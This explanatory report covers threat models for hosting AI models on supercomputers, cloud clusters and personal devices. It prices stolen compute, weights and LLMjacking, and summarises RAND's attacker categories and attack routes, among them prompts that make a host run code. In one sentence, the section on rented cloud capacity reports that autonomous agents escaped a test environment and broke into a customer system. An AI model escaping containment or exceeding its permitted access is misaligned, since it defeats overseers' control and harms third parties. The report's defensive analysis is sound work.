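# Threat models for hosting powerful AI systems on supercomputers, cloud clusters and consumer devices

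## What has to be protected and the three kinds of host

A threat model describes what needs protecting, who would attack it and how, and which defences are worthwhile. Here the things to protect are powerful AI models and the machines that train or run them. Those machines may be a university supercomputer with hundreds of users, a company's own building full of AI chips, capacity that a business rents by the hour, or somebody's phone. They have different owners and different people can get access to them, so a precaution that makes sense on one can be pointless on another.

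Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, treat threat modelling as a kind of risk assessment that covers the attacker's side as well as the defender's. Their draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is meant for organisations that would otherwise rely only on generic lists of best practice. The security consultant Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the system is, what could go wrong with it, what its owners will do about that, and whether they did the job well enough. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, open the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* with nearly the same questions.

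Those questions suit any software. For a machine that holds a valuable model, "what could go wrong" needs breaking up, because the answer depends on who is trying and what they would get for it. That gives five steps:

1. Value the target. Estimate what an attacker would gain from each thing on the machine, and what the owner would lose. The two sums can be far apart.
2. Choose the attackers. Decide which adversaries to plan for, from a bored amateur to a foreign intelligence service.
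3. Map the routes in. For each attacker, list the ways to the target: a stolen password, a flaw in shared hardware, a bribed employee, an unlocked door.
4. Choose defences. Pick the ones that close the likeliest routes at a cost the target's value can justify.
5. Judge what risk remains. Somebody has to accept it, or else keep the model off that machine.

The value comes first because it determines who will attack. A criminal who wants free computing will move on if a machine is too much trouble, but an intelligence service that wants one particular model has no other target. The steps also affect each other, since a new and easy route can open the system to attackers the owner had dismissed as too weak. The Manifesto warns against focusing on adversaries, assets or techniques at the expense of the whole, and favors continuous refinement over a single finished document.

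### Training, inference and weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored on disk as a collection of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the count in the billions. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or permission.

Training sets the model's weights. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This stage uses the most computing. It takes weeks or months and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic, most often graphics processors (GPUs). Some developers own their accelerators and others rent them. Later stages refine the model for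 particular uses, with less computing and a good deal of human labour.

Inference happens after training, whenever someone uses the model. For example, a person asks for a holiday itinerary, and the model produces one from what it learned in training. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but requests continue for as long as the model is in use, and newer "reasoning" models need more computing per answer because they write out intermediate steps first.

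Training and inference expose a model in different ways. Training keeps the weights and the training data together in a place that few outsiders need to access. Inference opens the system to requests from outsiders and puts the weights in the memory of whichever machine is answering. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that accelerators must often load the weights again for every small piece of output. A developer can therefore train a model in one guarded building, but each additional site that serves it holds another copy that could be stolen.

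### Five assets and how owners lose them

Computing time is the simplest asset to understand. An intruder with somebody's account runs programs on it, and the account holder pays. When criminals use stolen credentials to run language models this way, security firms call it LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes figures from Google's incident responders at Mandiant, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. The loss stops once the owner revokes the credentials, because the thief has nothing left to use.

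A thief who copies model weights leaves the original working, so the owner may notice nothing. Removing the thief from the system afterwards doesn't undo the theft, because nobody can recall the copy and the developer can't switch it off. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relaying a Financial Times story, reports that the strongest models take billions of dollars to develop, and that a thief gets much of the capability without that expense and can run the model without the developer's safety restrictions. The newspaper's sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level of the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale, which leaves both exposed to espionage by capable states.

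Data can also be stolen by copying. Some of it is training data, which is expensive to collect and often includes personal records that the law protects. The rest is users' prompts and documents, and the model's replies. Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. According to Greig, one of those customers, the workplace software company Notion, learnt of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there. Four days later Fireworks warned Notion that the intruders might already have reached its customers' data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, so the deletion came too late to protect those transcripts.

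Stolen data often harms people who never chose the host. Inc. Russia reports that Uber, another company with data at Fireworks, was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal details such as names, birth dates and licence numbers. A developer can make a stolen model obsolete by training a better one, but drivers have no similar way to make a stolen birth date useless.

The running service is also an asset, because customers may depend on it and an interruption wastes expensive hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who craft requests that need an unusual amount of computation, which crowds out other users' requests. In training, one failed server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Most of this loss is temporary, because large data centres have hardware failures daily, sometimes hourly, and their operators routinely save the state of a run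 so that they can resume it. If an attacker takes the service down, the owner loses the use of it during the outage and any work done since the last save.

The last thing to protect is the model's integrity, meaning that it is still the model its developer intended. An attacker can damage integrity without stealing anything, by adding corrupt examples to the training data or altering the weights. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers made a model substantially less accurate by disturbing a GPU's memory. An owner who notices the tampering and has a clean copy can easily repair the model. But tampering is hard to notice because the model keeps answering, and people may act on its answers for months before it is discovered.

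Passwords and access keys aren't listed separately because their value lies in what they open, so they are treated as part of the routes in. The Fireworks case, again from Inc. Russia, is an example. An attacker obtained an access key that the coding company Cursor had given to Fireworks, found more credentials in the material it exposed, and used them to publish a malicious extension. The theft of secrets at one company therefore led to a software integrity problem at another.

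### Who owns the machine and who can reach it

The three kinds of host are supercomputers, large clusters and consumer devices. For a large cluster, a company can build its own AI data centre or rent capacity from a cloud provider. Arrangements vary, but these are the usual ones.

| Host | Who owns it | Who administers it | Who may run code on it | Who can touch the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
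| Shared supercomputer | A university, national laboratory or government agency | The owner's technical staff | Every researcher with an account | Staff and contractors on site |
| Dedicated AI data centre | An AI developer, or a company that builds for one | The operator's engineers | The developer's engineers; outsiders mostly just send requests | Staff, contractors and hardware suppliers |
| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud provider | The provider, for the hardware and the barriers between customers; each customer, for its own software | Any paying customer | The provider's staff and contractors |
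| Desktop, laptop or phone | A person or an employer | The same person, or the employer's IT department | The user, and the makers of every app the user installs | Whoever is holding it |

A supercomputer is a pool of servers connected by very fast networks. Scientists built such machines for simulations and now also train AI models on them. Their purpose is to let many people run their own programs, so the owner can't treat unfamiliar code as a sign of attack. Ordinary users don't control the operating system and have to trust the administrators to watch for flaws in it. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-05-07* (2026) describes an example from the university's research computing cluster. Staff learnt of a way to exploit the operating system through components that the cluster did not normally load, and they disabled those components without restarting the machines or interrupting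 anyone's work.

A dedicated AI data centre has much the same layout as a supercomputer, and Guo and Tomlinson divide both into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage. The data centre has far more accelerators, though, and the newest sites are much larger than the largest traditional supercomputers. Unlike a supercomputer, a data centre that serves a popular model accepts requests from the public, through a gateway that passes each one to a suitable server. These users send text or images and receive an answer, which gives them much less power than a researcher has on a supercomputer. The exception is a service that lets AI agents write and run programs for the user inside an isolated workspace. The people with deeper access are employees, contractors and administrators, and Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders.

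On rented hardware, the provider and its tenants split responsibility for security. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on hardware that other customers also use, and several tenants may share one accelerator. The provider keeps tenants isolated from one another, and each tenant secures its own programs. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into something running on Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the vulnerability was in a customer's code, not in Modal's own systems. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but tenants are normally responsible for securing the code they run.

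A customer can also depend on more companies than they realise. Notion passed some of its users' data to Fireworks, which kept development machines with an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) traces the second October break-in to that provider. When yet another company owns the model, the parties have different interests, which Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way trust dilemma: users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator has to guard the building's machines against malicious code from its own tenants.

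On a desktop, laptop or phone, most of these parties are the same person, who owns the device and installs the software. This is good for the user's privacy, because prompts need not leave the device. It is close to the worst case for a developer who wants to keep a model secret, because the legitimate customer is the person best placed to copy the weights, with physical possession of the device and unlimited time.

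### What changes when the weights are public

Developers release models in two ways. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own hardware and modify them. The developer then can't see how people use the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Open models can also be powerful. The Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks.

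A host of an open-weight model can drop the secrecy of the weights from its threat model, because anybody can download them, but the rest of the list still applies.

Compute still needs protection when the model is free, because running it is expensive. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It drew more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them probes for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed configuration files. One visitor sent complete instructions for an automated attack tool that would use the hijacked model to plan break-ins, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners. The tool's targets include self-hosted model servers left open to the internet. Local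 hosting can improve privacy and security, as Guo and Tomlinson say, but only if the owner keeps outsiders from reaching the server.

Users' data still needs protection when a model's weights are open, because prompts pass through the host's machine whoever made the model. Notion, for example, was using Fireworks partly to serve open-weight models inside its own product. Integrity also still needs protection, and may matter even more, since one altered file on a popular download site could reach a great many machines. Anyone could download the public models on Hugging Face, the main public host of open models, but users still needed to know whether they had been tampered with. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had found no evidence of tampering with those models.

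Weights derived from an open model may still need to be kept secret. When a company trains an open model further on its own records, nobody else has the new weights, and they may reveal something about the records. Fireworks, which specialises in serving open models, said its first October breach had affected "incomplete models", datasets and secrets for a limited set of accounts. The models were probably customers' own versions, since the original open models are already public.

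## Estimating what an attacker gains from stolen compute and stolen models

Computing time is the easiest asset to price, because people rent it by the hour and publish the rents. A thief who takes over somebody's accelerators gains roughly:

Gain = N × T × v − B

N is the number of accelerators, T is the number of hours before somebody notices and cuts the thief off, v is what one accelerator earns the thief in an hour, and B is the cost of breaking in. The victim's loss has the same shape:

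Loss = N × T × p + C

Here p is the market price of an accelerator-hour, and C is the cost of cleaning up, which includes finding out what happened, rebuilding machines, replacing passwords and keys, and doing without the service in the meantime.

Dividing the loss by the gain cancels N and T, which appear in both lines. If we ignore B and C, the victim loses p/v dollars for every dollar the thief makes, regardless of how many chips the thief uses or for how long.

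The victim's loss is usually much larger than the thief's gain. The market price of computing covers the chip, the building, the electricity, the staff and the provider's profit. The thief earns only what he can get for something he can sell anonymously, and he has no reason to be frugal with computing he doesn't pay for. A job that earns five cents from an hour of computing worth $3 would lose money for a paying customer, but the thief keeps the five cents as profit. The cost of clean-up adds to the victim's loss without adding to anyone's gain.

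For rented machines, the victim's loss is the market price of the stolen time, which appears on the bill. For machines the victim owns, the loss depends on what they would otherwise have been doing. If accelerators were idle, their owner loses little more than the cost of electricity. On a fully booked university supercomputer (intruders apparently used several of these for cryptocurrency mining in 2020), the stolen hours come out of researchers' allocations, and the university would have to pay the market price to replace them elsewhere.

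A thief with the right credentials for a cloud account can also start new machines, so N depends on the account's limits rather than on how much computing the victim normally uses.

### What an accelerator-hour costs in 2026

Most published prices are for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals from "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, and the median advertised rate at $3.53. The two series use different data, so the gap between them doesn't show how large a discount customers can negotiate.

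The largest clouds charge more. Before an update due in October 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed reserved H100s in the United States at $5.19 an hour, the newer B200 at $12.36 and the B300 at $14.04. By 11 October, AWS's H100 rate had risen to $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, regularly updated). That comparison lists H100 prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour across more than 15 providers, so the same theft can cost one victim over four times as much as another.

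Until recently, the H100 lost value as it aged, as computer chips normally do. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, shows its rental price falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025. Demand then outgrew supply, and rents rose. One-year contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports, and on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents since January had risen 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. Prices for the six-year-old A100 had also risen.

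Prices also change sharply from month to month. On 7 September the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28, almost 22% more than a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). More recently SpaceX, which rents out spare AI capacity, cut its rate for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

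An owner who decided in 2025 that an ageing cluster wasn't worth much protection should therefore redo the estimate. This is getting easier because S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US price assessments for four Nvidia GPU models, both per GPU-hour and per million units of text generated.

### The same GPUs, used for mining and for selling inference

Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, or cryptojacking, was the standard way to turn stolen computing into money before language models became popular. A miner's computer earns coins by doing repetitive calculations that keep a digital currency running. The security company Trend Micro points out that legitimate miners make little profit because they spend most of the coins' value on machines and power. Cryptojackers avoid these costs because the victim pays them.

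The best-known measurement of the damage is *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022). Lang worked for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, and studied a cybercriminal called TeamTNT, probably one person, who broke into badly secured cloud servers. Sysdig's researchers traced about 40 coins of the cryptocurrency Monero, worth about $8,100 at April 2022 prices, to TeamTNT's wallets. They then mined Monero on rented Amazon servers of various sizes and found that a coin cost a median of about $11,000 to produce. On that basis, TeamTNT's victims had paid about $430,000, or $53 for every $1 the thief made.

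The $430,000 is estimated from Amazon's prices, because nobody added up the victims' actual bills. Sysdig probably missed some wallets, but that hardly affects the ratio, which depends on the price of a coin and the cost of mining one. The ratio would halve if Monero doubled in value. It is also based on mining with ordinary processors, because most cloud servers had no GPU, and Lang notes that GPU mining would have been more lucrative.

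Estimating what a stolen H100 would earn from mining today takes some guesswork. The rental price sets a ceiling, because if an H100 could mine more than $2.74 worth of coins an hour, people would rent H100s for mining. A more realistic guess assumes that competition pushes mining income down to roughly the cost of electricity. An H100 at full load uses about 0.7 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to 7 cents an hour. Dividing the rental price by Lang's figure of 53 gives a similar result, 5 cents at the neocloud price and 11 cents at Amazon's.

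A thief who controls ten servers with eight H100s each for 50 hours, about the length of a weekend, has 4,000 GPU-hours. If mining earns 7 cents per GPU-hour, he makes $280.

The thief could instead install an open-weight model on the same machines and sell access to it. Resellers of stolen AI access offer discounts of 40% to 60%, so suppose he gets half the market price of the hardware, or $1.37 per GPU-hour. If customers keep every GPU busy, he makes $5,480. They probably won't, because he has to find them quickly and they know the service could disappear on Monday, so the table also shows what he makes if they use only a quarter of the capacity. All of the thief's figures exclude the cost of the break-in.

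| Use of 4,000 stolen H100-hours | Earned per GPU-hour | Thief's takings | Victim's bill at $2.74 an hour | Victim's bill per $1 taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | $0.07 | $280 | $10,960 | $39 |
| Selling inference, a quarter of capacity in use | $0.34 | $1,370 | $10,960 | $8 |
| Selling inference, all capacity in use | $1.37 | $5,480 | $10,960 | $2 |

At Amazon's price of $5.97 an hour, the bill would be $23,880 and the mining ratio would rise to 85. Clean-up would add $8,000 if two engineers spent a week on it at $100 an hour each.

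The mining income is the least certain number in the table, but it would have to be about twenty times higher to match the income from a busy inference service. Selling inference could also earn more than the table shows, because a well-run service charges customers more than the rental price of its chips. However, it takes more work than mining, because a miner needs no customers and receives the coins automatically.

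The example also shows how much quick detection can discourage a thief. Suppose the break-in cost him $200. Mining on 80 GPUs brings in $5.60 an hour, so he needs about 36 hours to recover that. If he sells inference at full capacity instead, he needs less than two hours. An owner who checks the machines every morning could therefore make mining unprofitable, but a thief could still profit from selling inference.

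That reassurance depends on the thief having spent $200 on this one victim, but automation spreads the cost of breaking in over many victims. TeamTNT allegedly compromised more than 10,000 machines in one campaign. Trend Micro notes that when each extra break-in costs almost nothing, even a few hours of access can be profitable, and rival gangs fight for time on the same machines.

### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

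Instead of GPU time, a thief can steal an account with a company that runs language models. He then has no software to install, and he can offer closed-weight models that he couldn't run himself. These companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes, so the formulas use tokens and token prices in place of GPU-hours and rents.

In May 2024, Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen cloud credentials to access hosted AI models. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of the web framework Laravel. They had a tool for checking credentials against ten AI services without running any real prompts. Sysdig also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that could pass other people's requests through the stolen accounts, so that the thief could sell access without giving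 buyers the credentials.

Brucato put the worst case for a victim at over $46,000 a day. This comes from a price list and a usage limit, and no victim had paid it. Amazon allowed an account to process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Tokens cost $0.008 per thousand going in and $0.024 per thousand coming out, an average of $0.016. Running at the limit all day in four of Amazon's regions would therefore cost:

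500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the earlier worst-case figure to more than $100,000 a day to account for newer models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that cost two to three times as much. Sysdig's later accounts use an average price of $45 per million tokens for Claude 3 Opus, which would give $129,600 a day under the same limits.

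The original limits allow 2.88 billion tokens a day, so each $1 in the average price per million tokens adds $2,880 to the daily bill. A model that charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens averages $15, which makes the daily bill $43,200. For a small model averaging $1, the bill is $2,880. Anyone with an account can update the estimate with their own limits and their provider's current prices.

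Actual bills suggest that these figures were plausible. Sysdig reported in October 2024 that one LLMjacking attack had cost a victim $30,000 in three hours. That is $10,000 an hour, nearly twice the hourly rate in the Claude 3 Opus calculation, so losses can exceed the supposed worst case on accounts with higher limits. The Mandiant responders quoted earlier have since seen more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in one day.

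The best evidence on what thieves earn comes from a proxy that left its usage statistics visible. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the proxy handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. The proxy's own counter showed a cost of $21,868, which was too low because it priced every token as input, the cheaper kind. Sysdig used the average of the input and output prices instead and got $49,596.

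Sysdig's figure is probably too high. The totals average nearly 17,000 tokens per prompt, and chat replies are rarely close to that long. Most of the tokens were presumably earlier conversation that users sent back as input, so the true cost was likely nearer the lower figure. The same objection applies to the worst-case calculations, which also assume that half the tokens are output.

The account holders were paying for between $4,800 and $10,800 of use a day. The operator can't have been earning close to that much, because access cost each customer only $30 for 30 days, or $1 a day. If each customer sent 30 prompts a day, the traffic would imply about 970 customers, and the victims would have lost between $5 and $11 for each dollar the operator took. The operator would have done much better than TeamTNT, whose victims lost $53 for each dollar it took, but this estimate depends on a guess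 about the number of customers.

In its 2025 article, Sysdig also says that LLMjacking can cost several hundred thousand dollars a month. The appendix lists monthly costs by provider, including $583,200 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $13 million for IBM's Watson. Sysdig says it got these numbers by asking ChatGPT, so they aren't suitable for budgeting.

By the end of 2025, the trade in stolen AI access had something like a supply chain. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces one campaign to a marketplace called silver.inc. Bots searched the internet for AI servers that people had left open, including models that hobbyists and companies were running themselves. Machines linked to silver.inc tested what the bots had found, usually two to eight hours after a public scan. The marketplace then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, advertised it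 on Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Because the servers were decoys, the figure measures attempts rather than how much anybody stole. In a longer version of the report, Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions, which took place over 40 days, to several attackers rather than to silver.inc alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. The published average of 972 attacks a day doesn't quite match the total, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day.

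Pillar and Sysdig both sell products that defend against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to make those attacks sound expensive and common. The discounts and the $30 subscription are more trustworthy than the worst cases because the sellers of stolen access advertised them.

The speed of these attacks may matter more to an owner than the daily totals. Of the roughly 85,000 unauthorised requests that Sysdig tracked in 2024, 61,000 came within a single three-hour period. An owner who checks the bill monthly, or even daily, will find out too late. A hard spending limit caps the bill without anyone watching, however many machines or tokens the thief tries to use.

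### What stolen weights are worth

The stolen weights of a leading model are much harder to price than stolen compute, because they have no published rental rate. The obvious starting point is the billions of dollars in development costs that the thief avoids.

Stealing a model's weights saves development costs only for an attacker who would otherwise have paid them. That could include a rival AI company or a government with its own AI programme, but not a criminal gang. The gang could instead use a stolen account or download an open-weight model for free, so the stolen weights are worth only as much as they improve on those options. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities more cheaply by training on its answers, which limits what it would pay for the weights.

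Even a rival that steals a model's weights doesn't get everything the developer paid for. The weights are the result of many failed experiments but reveal only part of what the developer's staff learned from them, so the rival may not know how to make the next model.

The second source of value is the advantage over competitors, and it doesn't last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model catches up with the stolen one, anybody can have the same ability for free. If the advantage shrinks steadily over that time, its total value is:

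Value = A × L ÷ 2 − H − B

A is the monthly value of the advantage at the time of the theft, L is the number of months until an open model matches the stolen one, H is the cost of hardware to run the model, and B is again the cost of the break-in.

Suppose, for illustration, that stealing a new model would give a rival company an advantage worth $50 million a month at first, falling steadily to zero over four months. Stolen at the start, the model is worth $100 million before costs. Stolen two months later, it is worth $25 million, because the advantage has dropped to $25 million a month and only two months remain. Halving the time left cuts the value to a quarter, whatever the starting figure. The time the thief spends smuggling the weights out and getting them to run also comes out of the four months.

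Commercial thieves have the most to gain from stealing a model before or around the time of its release, so that is when developers most need to protect against them. Once open models have overtaken a model, it has little commercial value, however much it cost to train.

The four-month lag is an average over general ability, though. Open models may catch up faster in some fields than in others, and the lag would grow if the companies that publish the strongest open models stopped doing so. The average is also of little use to a company assessing weights it has trained on its own records, because nobody will release an open copy of those.

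The hardware cost depends on what the thief wants to do. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the thief needs at least two servers. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, two would cost about $32,000 for 30 days. A serious criminal group could afford that, and it would be a negligible expense for a state. A public service with 1,000 such servers would cost nearly $16 million a month, and it would have to hide where its model came from while advertising for customers. Stolen weights are therefore more useful for private purposes than for selling access to the public.

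The private purpose may be something the developer's safeguards would block, and there is clearly some demand for a model without them. Most of the prompts Sysdig captured from LLMjackers were for role play, and one script the company recovered started again whenever the model declined to answer. But those users paid very little, since they could share a stolen account for $30 a month, and users can also remove refusals from open-weight models.

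The people who would pay a lot for a stolen model are those who need abilities that no open model has yet, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. A group that needs only one successful attack can do all its damage in the four months before open models catch up, and the damage doesn't fade afterwards.

A developer whose model is stolen still has the model and can keep selling it, so its loss isn't the training cost. It loses some of its lead, pays for an investigation and may lose customers who no longer trust it. If somebody uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. A developer that spends only enough on security to protect its own revenue will therefore spend too little from everyone else's point of view.

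### Attackers who don't follow the money

The formulas work best for thieves who could just as well steal from someone else. Governments are the most important exception. An intelligence service may want a model to study a rival country's progress or to use against that country, and it doesn't need to profit from the theft. The four-month lag is also less reassuring here, because a state may care more about having an ability now than about how much it will cost later.

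A saboteur who corrupts a training run or wrecks a cluster earns nothing from it, so v is zero and the gain formula predicts no attack. The loss formula is more useful here because a saboteur wants the loss to be large. So does an extortionist, who can demand up to what the victim would lose by refusing. A hospital that keeps patient records on a cheap server may be a poor target for cryptocurrency mining but a very good one for blackmail.

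Some people want access that they can't buy. Sysdig traced one set of prompts to a student at a Russian university who was using stolen Amazon credentials to work on a degree project about a chatbot. Sanctions had made it hard for people in Russia to get an account legally, so the ordinary price of tokens is a poor measure of what they were worth to the student.

Other intruders don't want the host's computing power and use the host only to reach other systems. The servers that drew most of Pillar's traffic in late January can give an intruder a way into a company's source code, databases and cloud accounts. Stealing time on a small test machine with one old GPU would gain an intruder little, but if the machine holds the password to all the company's other systems, its rental price is almost irrelevant to the risk.

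## Deciding which attackers to plan for

An intelligence service might spend a million dollars on a break-in, but somebody who hopes to make a few hundred dollars won't. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories according to their resources, lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimates each category's chances of success with each method. It also describes five levels of defence to match the five categories.

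The attacker categories and the list of attacks come from research that considered only the theft of model weights. An owner who worries more about stolen computing time or a corrupted model can still use the categories, but needs a different list of attacks.

### Five categories of attacker

RAND calls the categories OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Each describes a single operation, so the same intelligence service might run an OC5 operation against one company and OC4 operations against a hundred others.

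| Category | People and skills | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack tools | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
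| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million, far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and experts in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, means to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
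| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

Insiders are in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate. The two otherwise have little in common. A disgruntled researcher may have no hacking skills and no budget, but he already has permission to use the model.

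Comparing these budgets with a target's value gives a rough idea of which attackers it can attract. The 4,000 stolen GPU-hours in the earlier example would bring in $5,480 at most, enough to pay for an OC1 operation but not a full OC2 one. Stealing model weights can justify a much larger budget, since even an OC4 operation costs little compared with developing a leading model. A rival company with $10 million to spend still isn't an OC4 attacker, because it lacks a state's legal cover and power to intercept communications.

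The budgets can also understate a state's capabilities. A state reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it far less than developing them from scratch.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND scores 38 attacks from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The attacks fall into nine groups, and the table shows one example from each.

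| Group (number of attacks) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Exploiting a flaw in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
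| AI-specific attacks (5) | Sending a prompt that makes the host run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Corrupting outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

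A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no update can fix it. An amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and using one, a lone professional 20–40%, a criminal syndicate 60–80%, and a state more than 80%. Prices partly explain these differences. RAND found that single zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an amateur can't afford one and a lone professional would have to spend the whole budget on the cheapest. A syndicate could buy several or look for its own. Its chance of having zero-days available in bulk, which is listed separately, is lower, at 20–40%.

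Some scores for weak attackers are uncomfortably high. RAND gives an amateur with $1,000 a 40–60% chance of making some progress by tricking employees. Other attacks are realistic only for states, such as getting a spy hired or picking up secrets from signals that equipment emits. RAND counts eight of these, but nine attacks in its table score 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker and higher for a state.

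The scores don't give the chance of losing the weights. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to them, and assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic defences. A thief usually needs several successes in a row. If he needs three, each with a 60–80% chance, he gets through them all 22–51% of the time, assuming that the steps are independent. On the other hand, an owner may face many attackers. If ten groups each have a 5% chance, which would score only a 1, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

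1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

### How far to trust the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its chapter on methods (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others included government security specialists and independent AI experts. RAND asked them for estimates, showed them draft scores to correct, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. It listed an attack if there was evidence that somebody had carried it out, if several experts testified that it had happened in secret, or if a majority thought it was new but likely.

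Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are not mathematical averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Showing people a draft number also tends to pull their answers towards it. A published 3 could mean that everybody said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5.

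Experts agreed most about digital attacks and about attackers in categories OC1 to OC3, where there is plenty of evidence. They disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and what states can do. They generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but only two of the 32 experts were included as specialists in insider threats.

The scores are therefore good for ranking attackers and finding routes an owner has overlooked. They are a poor basis for saying a particular defence will cut the risk by 15%, because nobody derived them by counting attempts and successes.

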